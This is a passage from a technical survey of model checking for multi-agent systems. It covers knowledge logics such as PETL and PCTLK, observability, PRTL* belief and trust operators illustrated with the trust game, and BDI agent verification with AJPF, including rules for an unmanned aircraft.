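The checker evaluates a formula from the inside out and finds the set of states in which each part is true. For the standstill formula, it proceeds as follows:

1. `wait` is true in states {2, 3, 4, 5}.
2. For `K{B} wait`, the checker keeps the states whose B-class lies entirely inside that set. B's classes are {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5}, so the result is {4, 5}.
3. `!K{B} wait` is the complement, {1, 2, 3}.
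4. For `K{A} !K{B} wait`, the A-classes {1} and {2} lie inside that set, but {3, 4} and {5} do not. The result is {1, 2}.
5. The checker intersects {1, 2} with the states labelled `stuck`.
6. It computes the maximum probability of reaching the remaining states and compares it with 0.05.

The checker handles shared, distributed and common knowledge as in step 2, except that it merges the classes for shared knowledge, intersects them for distributed knowledge and chains them together for common knowledge. The first five steps take little computation, but the last takes a lot because the checker has to search all memoryless uniform policies.

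"Eventually" is a special case of "until", so one method serves for both. Let x(s) be the probability of reaching the target from state s. It is 1 in the target, and 0 where the target is out of reach or the condition before "until" fails. For every other state,

x(s) = Σ p([s]1, a1) · … · p([s]n, an) · Σ T(s, a1…an)(t) · x(t),

where the first sum runs over all combinations of actions and the second over next states t. Each p is a switch. It is 1 if the agent takes that action in that class and 0 if not, and exactly one switch per class is on. Since the switches belong to classes and not to single states, an agent cannot act differently in two states that look the same to it.

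The result is a mixed-integer non-linear program, because the switches must be whole numbers while the probabilities are real, and the equations multiply unknowns together. An ordinary PCTL check on an MDP needs only a linear program. Fu and colleagues pass the problem to Z3, an SMT solver, which looks for values that satisfy a mix of logical and arithmetic constraints. They also tried CPLEX, a commercial optimizer, but it rejected the problems because they were not convex.

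The equations are enough for minimum probabilities, but loops can produce false answers for maximum probabilities. Fu and colleagues give an example with four states, all of which the agent can tell apart. State 0 leads to state 1. In state 1, action a leads to the target or to a dead end with probability 0.5 each, while action b leads back to state 0. The correct maximum probability of reaching the target from either state 0 or state 1 is 0.5. But if the agent always chooses b, it loops forever and the equations reduce to x(0) = x(1), which any number satisfies. A solver maximizing the value will select b and return 1, even though that policy never reaches the target.

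To prevent this, the program gives each state a whole number f(s), which stands for its distance from the target and is 1 in the target itself. Any other state either has f(s) = 0, which forces x(s) to be 0, or has a possible next state t with f(s) = f(t) + 1. If the agent chooses b, states 0 and 1 would each have to be one step further from the target than the other, which is impossible, so both distances and both probabilities are 0. If the agent chooses a, the distances are 3, 2 and 1 along the way to the target, and the maximum is 0.5.

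### How it performed

Fu and colleagues tested the algorithm on two models from the International Probabilistic Planning Competitions of 2011 and 2014, using a desktop computer with 8 GB of memory. In the navigation model, two robots cross a grid on which every square may make them disappear. In the reconnaissance model, one robot carries a camera and the other a water sensor, and hazards can damage both instruments. These are the largest cases they report for each kind of query:

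| Model | Query | States | Transitions | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, 3 × 4 | Maximum probability of reaching a goal | 196 | 2,194 | 5,411 s | – |
| Navigation, 6 × 5 | Minimum probability of reaching a goal | 2,080 | 27,794 | 565 s | 0 |
| Reconnaissance, 4 × 4 | Maximum probability that both robots always know they are on different squares | 9,216 | 88,209 | 4,473 s | 1 |
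| Reconnaissance, 5 × 5 | Minimum probability of taking a good picture and finding water | 22,500 | 239,121 | 15,715 s | 0 |

The results on the larger models overstate how well the method scales, because the answers are all 0 or 1. For example, the minimum probability for the reconnaissance task is 0 because the robots can choose never to use their instruments. Computing the maximum probability of reaching a goal is more demanding, and took 128 seconds for 97 states but an hour and a half for 196. Without any uniformity requirement, PRISM handled the mine-hunting boat's 270,268 states in under a minute. A doctoral thesis by Kurpiewski (2025) still describes exact checking of what agents can achieve with imperfect information as intractable for many real applications.

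The knowledge operators add almost no running time. On the 4 × 4 reconnaissance grid, "the robots are always on different squares" took 4,454 seconds and "both robots always know that they are" took 4,473 seconds. Z3's search for a policy took nearly all of that time.

In their most informative experiment, Fu and colleagues varied what two robots could see on a 2 × 5 navigation grid. They computed the maximum probability that neither robot ever disappears and robot 1 always knows they are on different squares. They then computed it again using the distributed knowledge of both robots instead of robot 1's knowledge.

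| What each robot can see of the other | Robot 1 always knows | The two together always know |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.338 |
| Whether they are on the same square | 0.338 | 0.338 |
| Whether the other is within two squares | 0 | 0.622 |

The relation ∼i determines both what a robot knows and what its policy can respond to. Robots that can tell when the other is near can avoid it, which raises the joint figure to 0.622. Robot 1 alone still scores 0, presumably because a robot "within two squares" might be on robot 1's own square. Learning that they share a square gives robot 1 the knowledge it lacked but does not improve the joint figure, because by then the requirement has already failed.

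### The EPMC-PETL tool

The algorithm later became part of a more general tool, described in *EPMC Gets Knowledge in Multi-Agent Systems* (Fu, Hahn and colleagues, 2022). EPMC-PETL adds the knowledge operators to EPMC, a model checker built from plug-ins. Each agent is a module in an extended version of PRISM's language. At every step, each agent chooses one of its own actions, so modules do not synchronize on shared action names as they would in PRISM.

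The engineer writes each agent's classes as formulas. In the flashing example, the formula `state=3 | state=4` in A's block would put those two states in one class. A state that satisfies none of an agent's formulas gets a class of its own. This default is risky because, if the engineer forgets a formula, the agent can identify the state exactly and knows everything that is true in it. The agent then looks better informed than it is, and the output may show no sign of the mistake.

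EPMC-PETL offers the exact method with an SMT solver and an approximate one based on UCT, a search technique that samples runs and balances promising actions against ones it has seldom tried. The search records the actions already chosen for each agent and excludes any that would make a policy non-uniform. The user sets a time limit, a maximum depth and the balance between old and new actions. The search can find a dangerous policy, but failing to find one does not prove that none exists. The published experiments were meant to show how flexibly the plug-ins combine, not to measure performance, so they give little indication of how accurate the approximation is.

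### Using PRISM, or sampling

If the agents' policies are fixed, the difficult search is unnecessary. The model is then a Markov chain, and in each state an agent either knows a fact or does not. An engineer could work out by hand that `K{B} wait` holds in states 4 and 5, label those states and use PRISM without modifying it.

*Probabilistic and Epistemic Model Checking for Multi-Agent Systems* (Wan, 2015) automates a translation of this kind. Wan worked on the method with Jamal Bentahar and others. Their logic, PCTLK, adds two operators to PCTL, one for knowledge and one that puts a probability bound on knowledge. The method translates both the model and the formula into forms that PRISM accepts, so it can use PRISM's compact storage of large models. The group applied it to NetBill, a protocol for paying for online purchases, and to the dining philosophers, a standard puzzle in which neighbours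 at a table share forks. Wan also compared its speed and scalability with those of two dedicated knowledge checkers, MCK and MCMAS, on the dining cryptographers problem, in which a group tries to find out whether one of its members paid for dinner, but not which one.

The translation was later extended to concurrent systems with open choices. However, PRISM's policies for an ordinary MDP need not be uniform, so the problem of the car in the fog returns. Fu and colleagues argue that the original translation cannot handle uniform policies. PCTLK is therefore more practical when every agent follows a known rule, and PETL is more practical when the engineer wants the worst case over rules the agents could follow.

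Ramesh and Rao deal with large numbers of agents by sampling. If each of n agents has k possible local states, there can be k^n global states, and testing K may mean checking all those that look alike to the agent. Their program instead draws a random sample of M such states and reports that the agent knows φ if φ is true in all of them. If the agent does know φ, the program always reports it, but it can also report that the agent knows φ when it doesn't. If φ is false in a share f of the states, the sample misses every such exception with probability (1 − f)^M, so the program is most likely to miss rare exceptions, which matter most for safety. With the 102 samples that they use for 30 agents, this probability is about 0.5% if f is 5%, but 36% if f is 1%.

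In the main example, a disease spreads among the agents, and the model checker computes how likely an agent is to know within ten steps that at least 60% are infected. For 30 agents, sampling took 0.19 seconds and gave 0.792, while the exhaustive test took almost 16 hours and gave 0.778. With two knowledge operators in one formula, the gap widened to 0.50 against 0.40. Both answers to the simpler query are puzzling, because an agent that sees only its own health can never rule out that everybody else is healthy, so by the definition of knowledge the probability should be 0. Users of the program define which global states count as possible, and the results presumably depend on that definition. The example is convincing evidence that sampling saves time, but it reveals little about what the agents know.

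### How much agents can observe of each other

Sometimes we want to know whether one agent could ever find out what another has done. *Probabilistic Strategy Logic with Degrees of Observability* (Mu, Motamed and colleagues, 2025) starts from opacity, a concept from computer security. A property is opaque to an observer if every run that has it looks the same to the observer as some run that lacks it. It is observable if no run that has it looks the same to the observer as a run that lacks it. The knowledge operator K compares states at one moment, whereas these definitions compare whole runs, so they take into account evidence that arrives after the event.

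Most cases lie in between, so Mu and colleagues also define a degree of observability, which is the probability that a run with the property looks different from every run without it. In their example, agent 1 sends a message and agent 2 tries to copy it. The attempt fails with probability 0.8, succeeds and sets off a warning with probability 0.1, and succeeds unnoticed with probability 0.1. Agent 1 sees only the warning. Copying succeeds with probability 0.2, and agent 1 can recognize it in half of those cases, so its degree of observability is 0.5. PETL's K would give the same ratio in this simple case, because agent 1 knows the message was copied exactly when it sees the warning.

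The logic can also quantify over strategies (policies). One of the paper's sample formulas is true if, whatever agent 1 does, the other agents can act so that an event with probability at least 0.9 has a degree of observability of at most 0.1 for agent 1. In traffic, a similar formula could be used to check whether a vehicle can hide its intention to cut in. Mu and colleagues prove that such formulas can be checked for memoryless strategies, but the theoretical complexity is very high and they provide no implementation.

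The degree of observability measures certainty but not suspicion. If the probabilities in the example are changed so that the theft succeeds unnoticed with probability 0.89, sets off the warning with probability 0.1 and fails with probability 0.01, the degree falls to about 0.1. But if agent 1 sees no warning, it should now be 99% sure that someone has copied the message.

### The objection that knowledge cannot be false

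Logics of knowledge share this limitation, and it is their main weakness for safety. Accidents often happen because someone was confident and wrong, but PETL can express only that an agent acted without knowing. In the junction model, both yielding and assertive vehicles sometimes slow down, so vehicle A never knows which kind it has met. The probability that A goes without knowing that B is yielding is therefore the same as the probability that A goes, 0.78. This figure combines the 0.72 of encounters in which A goes and is right with the 0.06 in which it goes and is wrong.

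Certainty is sometimes the right standard. A designer may want a vehicle to enter a single-track tunnel only if it knows that the tunnel is empty, or may want an eavesdropper never to know who paid for dinner. Knowledge suits such cases, where a message or signal excludes the alternatives. But it gives a remote possibility as much weight as a likely one. Suppose we add a sixth state to the flashing example, in which A is going and flashes to warn B off, and B sees the flash. B cannot tell this state from 4 or 5, so it no longer knows in any state that A is waiting, however rare such warnings are. If the engineer leaves the sixth state out, the checker will report that B knows A is waiting, but on the road B will sometimes be wrong, because what B knows is guaranteed to be true only within the model.

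A more substantial approach is to add probabilities to knowledge. In *Symbolic Model Checking of Probabilistic Knowledge*, Huang, Luo and van der Meyden (2011) define Pr_i φ as the probability that agent i assigns to φ over the histories it cannot tell apart. For each sequence of observations and each state s, their algorithm computes the probability of seeing that sequence and ending in s, extending the sequence one step at a time. It then divides the total for the states where φ is true by the total for all states. This is Bayes' rule with normalization left until the end. They implemented the algorithm in MCK and used it to check two security protocols, including the dining cryptographers protocol.

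Their logic can express a confident mistake. The formula

X (Pr_A(yielding) ≥ 0.9 ⇒ yielding)

means that if A is at least 90% sure after its first look that B is yielding, then B is yielding. It fails in the junction model, because an assertive B sometimes slows and A's probability then rises to 0.923. The algorithm has narrow limits, however. It covers Markov chains only, each formula can involve the knowledge and probabilities of just one agent, and it must refer to a fixed number of steps ahead.

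The agents also share a common prior, meaning they all start from the model's own probabilities for its runs. *Undecidable Cases of Model Checking Probabilistic Temporal-Epistemic Logic* makes the same assumption. In the junction model, this assumption would force A's `prior` to equal the true `share` of yielding vehicles. A could still be unlucky with a particular vehicle, but it could not expect 80% of vehicles to yield when only half do.

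## How are degrees of belief and trust in another agent checked?

When agents share a common prior, chance can lead an agent to a false conclusion, but the probabilities it starts from are not wrong. Probabilistic rational temporal logic (PRTL*) relaxes this only for other agents' goals and intentions. Each agent has its own probabilities for these, which can be wrong. Xiaowei Huang and Marta Kwiatkowska published a first version in 2017, limited to the beliefs of one agent. Huang and colleagues extended it in 2019 to several agents and their beliefs about each other's beliefs.

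The running example is the trust game. Alice has 10 dollars and Bob has 5. If Alice withholds her money, both keep what they have. If she invests it with Bob, he turns the combined 15 dollars into 40. He then either shares, which leaves them with 20 dollars each, or keeps all 40.

### Agents that can change their minds

The underlying model is a stochastic game in which each agent observes only part of the state. PRTL* adds a mental state for each agent, which has two parts:

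- Goals are lasting attitudes, such as selflessness or a taste for risk. An agent can have several, and they may conflict.
- An intention is a commitment to one course of action. An agent has only one at a time, and each intention comes with a policy for carrying it out.

Alice's goal is either active or passive. She invests with probability 0.9 if active and 0.3 if passive. Bob is either an investor, who wants long-term profit, or an opportunist, who wants a quick gain. His intention is to share or to keep, and he always acts on it. Alice and Bob see each other's actions but not each other's goals or intentions.

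A run of the game contains both temporal transitions, which are actions in the world, and cognitive transitions, which are changes of goal or intention. In one run, Alice becomes active, Bob becomes an investor, Alice invests, Bob forms the intention to share, and Bob shares. Alice's investing and Bob's sharing are temporal transitions, and the other three steps are cognitive.

Each agent has a cognitive mechanism, which specifies the goals and intentions it may legally adopt in each state. Its cognitive strategy gives the probability that it adopts each of them after a given history. For example, once Alice has invested, Bob may legally intend either to share or to keep, but if he is an opportunist, he will only intend to keep.

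Writing out a cognitive strategy for every history would be impractical, so the engineer attaches a condition, called a guard, to each goal or intention. For example, if Bob is an investor, he intends to share when he believes with probability above 0.7 that Alice is active, and to keep otherwise, whereas an opportunist Bob always intends to keep. The checker evaluates the guards after each history and derives the strategy from them. A guard can also return a number, such as a degree of belief, and the agent then adopts each option with probability proportional to its guard's value.

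Three operators describe changes of mind directly. `G{A}` means that a statement holds whichever goals agent A might adopt, and `I{A}` means the same for A's intentions. `C{A}` means that A has some legal intention that would make the statement true. For example, `C{Bob} P<=0 [ X keep ]` means that Bob has a legal intention that rules out keeping the money on his next move. (The notation here imitates that of the tools.)

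The probability operator P follows only temporal transitions, so everyone's goals and intentions stay fixed in the calculation. The resulting collision probability would leave out the chance that a van driver loses patience and decides not to yield after all. The engineer would have to cover such changes with the three operators above or model them as events in the world.

### From preference functions to beliefs

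A preference function contains the probabilities that one agent assigns to another's changes of goal or intention. The name is slightly misleading, because the function describes what the agent expects, not what it would like. The paper uses these values:

- Bob thinks that Alice is active with probability 2/3 and passive with probability 1/3.
- Alice knows nothing about Bob's goals, so she gives investor and opportunist 1/2 each.
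- Alice thinks that an investor will share with probability 3/4 and that an opportunist will certainly keep the money.

To obtain a belief, the checker first computes how likely each history is from agent A's point of view. It multiplies the probability of the initial state by one factor for each step:

- for a step in the world, the model's own probability;
- for another agent's change of goal or intention, the value from A's preference function;
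- for A's own change of goal or intention, 1, because A knows its own mind.

If Pr_A(h) is the resulting product for a history h, then A's belief that h is what has happened is

be_A(h) = Pr_A(h) / Σ Pr_A(h′),

where the sum runs over all histories h′ that look the same to A as h does, including h itself. This is Bayes' rule again, applied to whole histories.

Before Alice moves, Bob's belief that she is active is 2/3. If she invests, it becomes

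(2/3 × 0.9) / (2/3 × 0.9 + 1/3 × 0.3) = 0.6 / 0.7 = 6/7, or about 0.86.

This is above his threshold of 0.7, so Bob shares the money if he is an investor. At this threshold, he shares only if his initial belief that Alice is active exceeds 7/16, or about 0.44. With a threshold of 0.9, he would keep the money even as an investor.

Bob can also be confident and wrong, and a joint property can express this:

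`P<=0.05 [ F (passive & B{Bob}>=0.8 active) ]`

The property holds if, when Alice is passive, the probability that Bob becomes at least 80% sure she is active is at most 0.05. But a passive Alice still invests with probability 0.3, and Bob then becomes 86% sure that she is active, so the property fails.

Agents can disagree about how likely the same outcome is. Suppose Alice is active and Bob is an investor. The true probability that both end up with 20 dollars is then 0.9, but Alice puts it at 0.9 × 1/2 × 3/4, or about 0.34, and Bob puts it at 2/3 × 0.9 + 1/3 × 0.3 = 0.7. Some of the disagreement comes from what each of them cannot see, but Alice is also misinformed. She thinks an investor might keep the money, but under Bob's rule an investor always shares if she invests.

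Agents can make this kind of error only about other agents' minds, because they all use the model's probabilities for events in the world and start from the same distribution over initial states. The framework could represent vehicle A's mistake about how many vehicles yield by treating vehicle B's type as a goal, but it could not represent a mistake about the reliability of A's own sensors.

### Belief, competence and disposition

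PRTL* has one operator for belief and two for trust in an agent to do something specific, such as share the money. Competence trust concerns whether the agent is able to do it, and disposition trust whether the agent is willing. This distinction comes from a theory of social trust by Rino Falcone and Cristiano Castelfranchi.

Suppose, for simplicity, that each agent's mental state settles how it acts. Let Pr(ψ; h) be the probability that ψ comes true after history h if nobody changes their mind, and let Pr(ψ; h, x) be the probability if agent B first adopts intention x. The operators are then:

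- **Belief**, `B{A}>=q ψ`, is true if Σ be_A(h) · Pr(ψ; h) ≥ q. In words, A believes with probability at least q that ψ will happen.
- **Competence trust**, `CT{A,B}>=q ψ`, is true if Σ be_A(h) · max Pr(ψ; h, x) ≥ q, where the maximum is over B's legal intentions. In words, A trusts to degree q or more that B is able to bring about ψ.
- **Disposition trust**, `DT{A,B}>=q ψ`, is true if Σ be_A(h) · min Pr(ψ; h, x) ≥ q, where the minimum is over the intentions B might actually adopt. In words, A trusts to degree q or more that B is willing to bring about ψ.

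Each sum runs over the histories that A cannot tell apart. For upper bounds such as `<=q`, the maximum and the minimum change places.

A car waiting at a junction may have an equally low degree of belief that a van will stop whether the van's brakes are failing, which is a problem of competence, or its driver is in a hurry, which is a problem of disposition. Flashing the headlights might persuade the hurried driver to stop, but it would not help if the brakes were failing.

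After Alice has invested, the values for "Bob will share" are as follows:

| | If Bob is an investor | If Bob is an opportunist | Alice's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence trust | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Disposition trust | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Belief | 3/4 | 0 | 3/8 |
| True probability | 1 | 0 | – |

Alice's values are averages of the two columns, because she thinks the two types are equally likely. (One of the paper's calculations swaps the columns for disposition trust, which does not affect the average.) Her competence trust is 1 because either type could legally decide to share. The true probability cannot be averaged in the same way, because the paper does not say how many Bobs are investors. If half of them are, Alice's belief of 3/8 is too low.

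Alice trusts Bob to share with degree 1/2 but believes that he will share with probability only 3/8, because the two operators use different information. Her belief relies on her own preference function, which gives an investor only a 3/4 chance of sharing. Disposition trust relies on the intentions that Bob's real strategy allows, which Alice cannot observe. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that using her preference function instead might be more natural. In this example, that would lower her disposition trust to 3/8, matching her belief. They kept the simpler definition because one agent's trust can appear inside another agent's belief, and the alternative would then require preferences about preferences.

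Under the published definition, Alice can be wrong about which type Bob is, but not about how each type behaves, so a safety check for misplaced trust will miss mistakes about behaviour. The engineer should check belief as well. Disposition trust also ignores how likely each intention is. If an investor shared 99% of the time and kept the money 1% of the time, the minimum would be 0, and Alice's disposition trust would fall from 1/2 to 0. The authors therefore recommend strategies that leave few intentions open.

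Alice's preference function can improve if she has some idea of how Bob makes decisions. She can have her own guards for when she expects him to adopt each intention. The checker multiplies her original probability for an intention by the value of its guard, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. If her guards matched Bob's real rule, her probability that an investor shares would rise from 3/4 to 1, and her belief that Bob will share would rise to 1/2.

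A full check thus has three steps. The checker works out the cognitive strategies from the guards, updates the preference functions, and then evaluates the formula. (No algorithm can do this for every model and formula, but some restricted versions of the problem are solvable.)

### How Bob's choice changes Alice's belief

Investing tells Alice nothing new about Bob, so her belief that he is an investor stays at 1/2 until he acts. If he shares, it becomes 1, because she thinks that opportunists never share. If he keeps the money, it becomes

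(1/2 × 1/4) / (1/2 × 1/4 + 1/2 × 1) = 1/5.

Suppose they play a second round with the same goals and preference functions, and Alice invests again. Her values before Bob's second choice are:

| First round | Belief that Bob is an investor | Disposition trust that he will share | Belief that he will share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob shared | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Bob kept the money | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.15 |

Under Bob's real rule, the probability of sharing is 1 in the first row and 0 in the second, so Alice is too pessimistic after he shares and too optimistic after he keeps the money. More rounds of sharing would not make her prediction more accurate, because she is already certain that Bob is an investor, and her estimate that investors share three times out of four stays the same unless she updates her preference function.

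Agents can also act on their trust. In the 2017 version, Huang and colleagues suggest that Alice might invest only if her disposition trust in Bob is at least 0.7. With the values above, she would invest after seeing him share. But she starts at 0.5, so she would not invest in the first round. Bob would then have nothing to share or keep, so she would learn nothing about him, and her trust could stay too low for her ever to invest.

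### Dependence, overtrust and beliefs about trust

Falcone and Castelfranchi also describe dependence, in which A either needs B to achieve something or would do better by relying on B. PRTL* has an operator for each case.

**Strong dependence**, `ST{A,B}>=q ψ`, is true if exactly one of `B{A}>=q ψ` and `CT{A,B}>=q ψ` is true. Normally this means that A does not believe ψ is currently likely enough, but believes B could make it so. The belief formula cannot be the only true one if B may legally keep its present intention, because B's best option is then at least as good as its current one. Alice strongly depends on Bob for a 90% chance of sharing, because her belief is 3/8 and her competence trust is 1. She does not strongly depend on him for a 30% chance, because she believes she already has it.

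**Weak dependence**, `WT{A,B}>= ψ`, compares what B will probably do with the best that A could do. It is true if

Σ be_A(h) · Σ ip(x) · Pr(ψ; h, x) ≥ Σ be_A(h) · max Pr(ψ; h, y),

where ip(x) is the probability that A gives to B adopting intention x, and the maximum is over A's own legal intentions y. In words, A expects B's likely changes of intention to serve ψ at least as well as any change of its own. If ψ is "the car gets through the junction within a minute", a car depends weakly on a van when waiting for the van to yield offers a better chance than any other plan the car could adopt.

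The definitions are not settled. In 2017, Huang and colleagues defined strong dependence using disposition trust, which requires Bob to be willing to help. By that definition, Alice would not strongly depend on Bob for a 90% chance of sharing, because her disposition trust is only 0.5. The later definition uses competence trust, which requires only that Bob be able to help.

The 2017 paper also shows how to check for overtrust. Suppose a rating agency has studied Bob's record and puts the probability that he is an investor at 0.3. The formula `DT{Alice,Bob}>0.3 investor` is true because Alice's value is 0.5, so she trusts Bob too much if the agency's rating is accurate.

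Trust can also appear inside a belief. For example,

`B{Bob}>=0.7 DT{Alice,Bob}>=0.5 [ F share ]`

means that Bob is at least 70% sure that Alice's trust in him to share is 0.5 or more. Bob might use this when deciding whether her trust is worth keeping. After she invests, the formula is true with certainty, because her disposition trust is exactly 0.5 whether she is active or passive.

To evaluate the inner formula, the checker uses Alice's actual preference function, as if Bob knew it. Bob can therefore be unsure about Alice's goals and what she has seen, but he cannot be wrong about how suspicious of him she was at the start. For example, a car that wrongly assumed other drivers trusted it would be hard to represent.

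### Where the numbers could come from

The method needs more input than an ordinary model checker:

| Input | In the trust game | Possible source |
|---|---|---|
| Actions, results and observations | Investing makes 40 dollars; both see all actions | Rules or physics of the situation |
| Goals, intentions and legal changes | Investor or opportunist; share or keep | Designer's judgement |
| A policy for each intention | An active Alice invests with probability 0.9 | Program code, or records of behaviour |
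| Guards | Bob shares if his belief exceeds 0.7 | Program code, or experiments |
| Preference functions | Alice gives each type of Bob 1/2 | Past dealings, social norms, surveys |

A robot's designer can inspect the robot's policies and guards but has to estimate those of the people around it. Huang and colleagues suggest using a uniform preference function when nothing is known. They also mention sensors that estimate a person's trust in a machine, whose estimates could supply or help validate preference values.

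Experiments with trust games are another source, although their results depend on who is playing. *In bot we trust?* reports an online experiment with 539 participants in which people returned less to bots than to other humans. A robot in Alice's position should therefore expect less sharing than a human would. *AI与人谁更可信?* (roughly, "Which is more trustworthy, AI or humans?") put people in Alice's role over repeated rounds. They invested equally often with human and AI partners at first but more often with AI partners later, partly because they were less likely to stop investing after a loss with an AI partner. A model fitted only to the first round would miss this difference.

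The framework also makes the demanding assumptions that each agent remembers everything it has observed and how many steps have passed, and that it can tell when another agent changes a goal or an intention, though not what the change was. It is easy to tell when Bob decides in a game with fixed turns, but a driver usually cannot tell when another driver has decided.

### Is trust a probability?

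Huang and colleagues cite a classical definition of trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor that party. By this definition, a probability is only part of trust, because it leaves out what is at stake. Suppose Alice believes with probability 3/8 that Bob will share, which would bring her 20 dollars. She can expect 7.50 dollars from investing, so she does better to keep her 10. If sharing brought her 40 dollars, she could expect 15 and would have good reason to invest, even though her belief about Bob was the same.

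A second objection is that people may not update their trust by Bayes' rule. The paper notes that people tend to remember recent experiences better and proposes adding memory decay in future work. A third is that two numbers, one for competence and one for disposition, may be too few to describe trust. According to *Committing to interdependence* (Razin and Feigh, 2021), research on human–robot interaction and game theory developed separate theories of trust for over three decades, with human–robot interaction concentrating on the dimensions of trust and what gives rise to it, and game theory on single decisions to trust. PRTL* includes competence and disposition but omits the belief that the task will be fulfilled, which is part of the theory it builds on.

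The argument for expressing trust as a number comes from that same theory, which treats the degree of trust as a function of how certain the relevant beliefs are. Deciding to rely on somebody is a further step, which PRTL* represents with a guard such as "invest if trust is at least 0.7". This answers part of the objection about stakes, since a higher stake can call for a higher threshold. But the logic has no way to calculate the threshold, so the engineer has to choose it.

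They also explain why they model goals and intentions instead of relying on credentials or reputation. A reputation score summarises past conduct, whereas a cognitive account also covers the other agent's state of mind and the truster's own preferences. Their practical concern is overtrust, as in a fatal crash of a Tesla on autopilot, reported in 2016, which they attribute to the driver's over-reliance on the system.

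The other argument for modelling trust comes from human behaviour. If both players care only about money, standard game theory predicts that Alice will withhold, yet most people in experiments invest. The prediction changes if Bob gains the equivalent of 5 dollars from earning Alice's trust and loses 20 from betraying it. A model with trust can therefore reproduce what people do, but this is weak evidence that trust is the reason, because the values 5 and 20 are illustrative and generosity could also lead people to invest.

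### Tools and later work

The 2019 paper is theoretical. It suggests a model checker for PRTL* as the natural next step, starting with formulas that cover only a limited number of steps, but no one appears to have built one.

Maciej Olejnik, the third author, took a different direction in a doctoral thesis, *Modelling human-like decision making and social trust using probabilistic programming* (2022). Its framework models agents that seek both physical rewards, such as money, and mental ones, such as keeping a partner's trust or avoiding guilt. The agents can be anything from erratic to almost perfectly rational. In an experiment where people played the trust game against a bot, the framework predicted their behaviour as well as the best existing methods, and sometimes better. This is a more serious test of the cognitive approach than the original example, but it does not test PRTL* itself.

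The accompanying software, *webppl cognitive agents*, simulates such agents and can infer their characteristics from data. That could help specify the preference functions, which are the hardest inputs to PRTL*. But the software does not check PRTL* formulas, and according to its documentation, it is unclear how to quantify mental attitudes.

*Computationally Grounded Quantitative Trust with Time* (Drawel, Bentahar and Qu, 2020) introduces a different logic, a temporal one with degrees of trust. It also implements a model-checking algorithm for that logic and tests the tool on a health-care scenario. *Quantitative Group Trust* (Bentahar, Drawel and Sadiki, 2022) extends the idea to trust within a group. Its method transforms the problem and then applies an existing model-checking algorithm, much as PCTLK relies on PRISM.

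An engineer can model a case as small as the trust game in ordinary PRISM, without a dedicated tool. The model would follow the style of the junction example, with Alice's preference values and Bob's real probabilities as separate constants. But the engineer would have to write each agent's belief update by hand, which would quickly become laborious with beliefs about beliefs.

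## How are agents checked when their beliefs are written in their programs?

In PRTL*, the checker has to work out what Bob believes from his preference function and the history of the game. Some agents' programs store their beliefs as data, so a checker can read them like any other variable. For example, it can look up whether an aircraft's control program believes that another aircraft is approaching.

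### The BDI cycle

A BDI agent is a program organised around beliefs, desires and intentions. Its beliefs are the facts it currently treats as true. Its desires are the goals and events it still has to deal with, and its intentions are the plans it has started to carry out. The programmer supplies a library of plans, each with a trigger, a condition on the agent's beliefs (the guard) and a series of steps. Vehicle A from the junction example might have this plan:

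`+!cross : B yielding(b) <- go`

It means that if A acquires the goal of crossing and believes that vehicle B is yielding, A goes. The agent works through its plans in a cycle:

1. It updates its beliefs with whatever its sensors and other agents report.
2. It picks an event, such as a new goal.
3. It finds the plans for that event whose guards are true given its beliefs, and picks one.
4. It adds the steps of that plan to its intentions.
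5. It carries out one step of one intention and starts again.

An agent often has several intentions under way and switches between them, so a step taken for one can make another fail. Testing easily misses such failures because they may depend on an unusual order of steps.

The formula B(a, φ), "agent a believes φ", is true whenever φ follows from the beliefs that agent a has stored. Unlike the knowledge operator K, it involves no comparison between states that look alike, and it can be true when φ is false. The agent's conclusions also may not be sensible. For example, if a programmer writes a plan that adds `yielding(b)` whenever the sun shines, A believes on every sunny day that B will yield.

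### AJPF and its export to PRISM

AJPF (Agent Java PathFinder) is a model checker for BDI programs. It builds on Java PathFinder, a model checker for Java code developed at NASA's Ames Research Center. An interpreter written in Java runs the agent program, and AJPF explores every possible run, checking it against a temporal formula that may contain operators for beliefs (B), goals and intentions. Several agent languages, including Gwendolen and GOAL, have interpreters that work with AJPF.

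AJPF checks the program that will run rather than a hand-built model of it, so a mistake can't be missed because the model differs from the program. It is slow, however, because every step of the agent's reasoning takes many steps of Java. In *Model Checking of vGOAL*, Yang and Holvoet (2024) cite one property that took nine hours to check with AJPF and 65 seconds with SPIN, a widely used non-probabilistic model checker. AJPF also explores the whole state space again for each property, and its result is only a yes or no.

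Dennis, Fisher and Webster addressed these problems in 2015 with a two-stage method. AJPF runs the agent program and exports the resulting states and transitions to SPIN or PRISM for checking. With PRISM, transitions can carry probabilities, so an engineer can calculate how likely the agent is to acquire a belief. According to Yang and Holvoet, PRISM was clearly faster than AJPF and SPIN in the experiments and accepted a wider range of properties. But the largest example had only 408 states, and AJPF still has to generate the model.

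Yang and Holvoet's language, vGOAL, does not use AJPF. A translator turns the agent program into a Markov chain for Storm. Each state records every agent's beliefs and current goals. They tried it on three warehouse robots that carry workpieces between stations and compete for the same locations. The smallest model they listed, with one delivery per robot, had 1,799 states and took a minute and a half to generate. The model with three deliveries per robot had 45,743 states and took almost seven hours to generate, and checking two properties took another 36 minutes.

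The translator also removes open choices by making the available actions equally likely when the program gives no probabilities for them. This does not affect the result for the safety property that Yang and Holvoet checked, that the robots stay safe with probability 1, because a single unsafe run would violate it however the choices were weighted. If the property instead used a probability bound such as 0.01, the result would be an average over random choices and could hide a worse case.

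### An unmanned aircraft and the Rules of the Air

A human pilot has to follow the Rules of the Air. The maker of a pilotless aircraft therefore needs evidence that the control program would make the decisions that a pilot would make. Webster, Fisher and colleagues, in *Model Checking and the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, investigated whether model checking could supply it. From about 50 pages of UK rules, they chose three:

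- When two aircraft approach head-on and might collide, each turns right.
- Near an aerodrome, an aircraft makes all its turns to the left unless told otherwise.
- An aircraft does not taxi without permission from air traffic control.

The first two can conflict, for example when the aircraft is about to turn left near an aerodrome and another appears ahead.

The researchers modelled the control system three times, for SPIN, for PRISM and as a Gwendolen program for AJPF. The SPIN and PRISM versions are simple reactive controllers, which respond to each message in a fixed way. In a simplified notation, the properties for PRISM were:

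- `P>=1 [ G (approaching => direction=right) ]`
- `P>=1 [ G (changing_heading & near_aerodrome & !approaching & !told_otherwise => direction!=right) ]`
- `P>=1 [ G (taxiing => clearance) ]`

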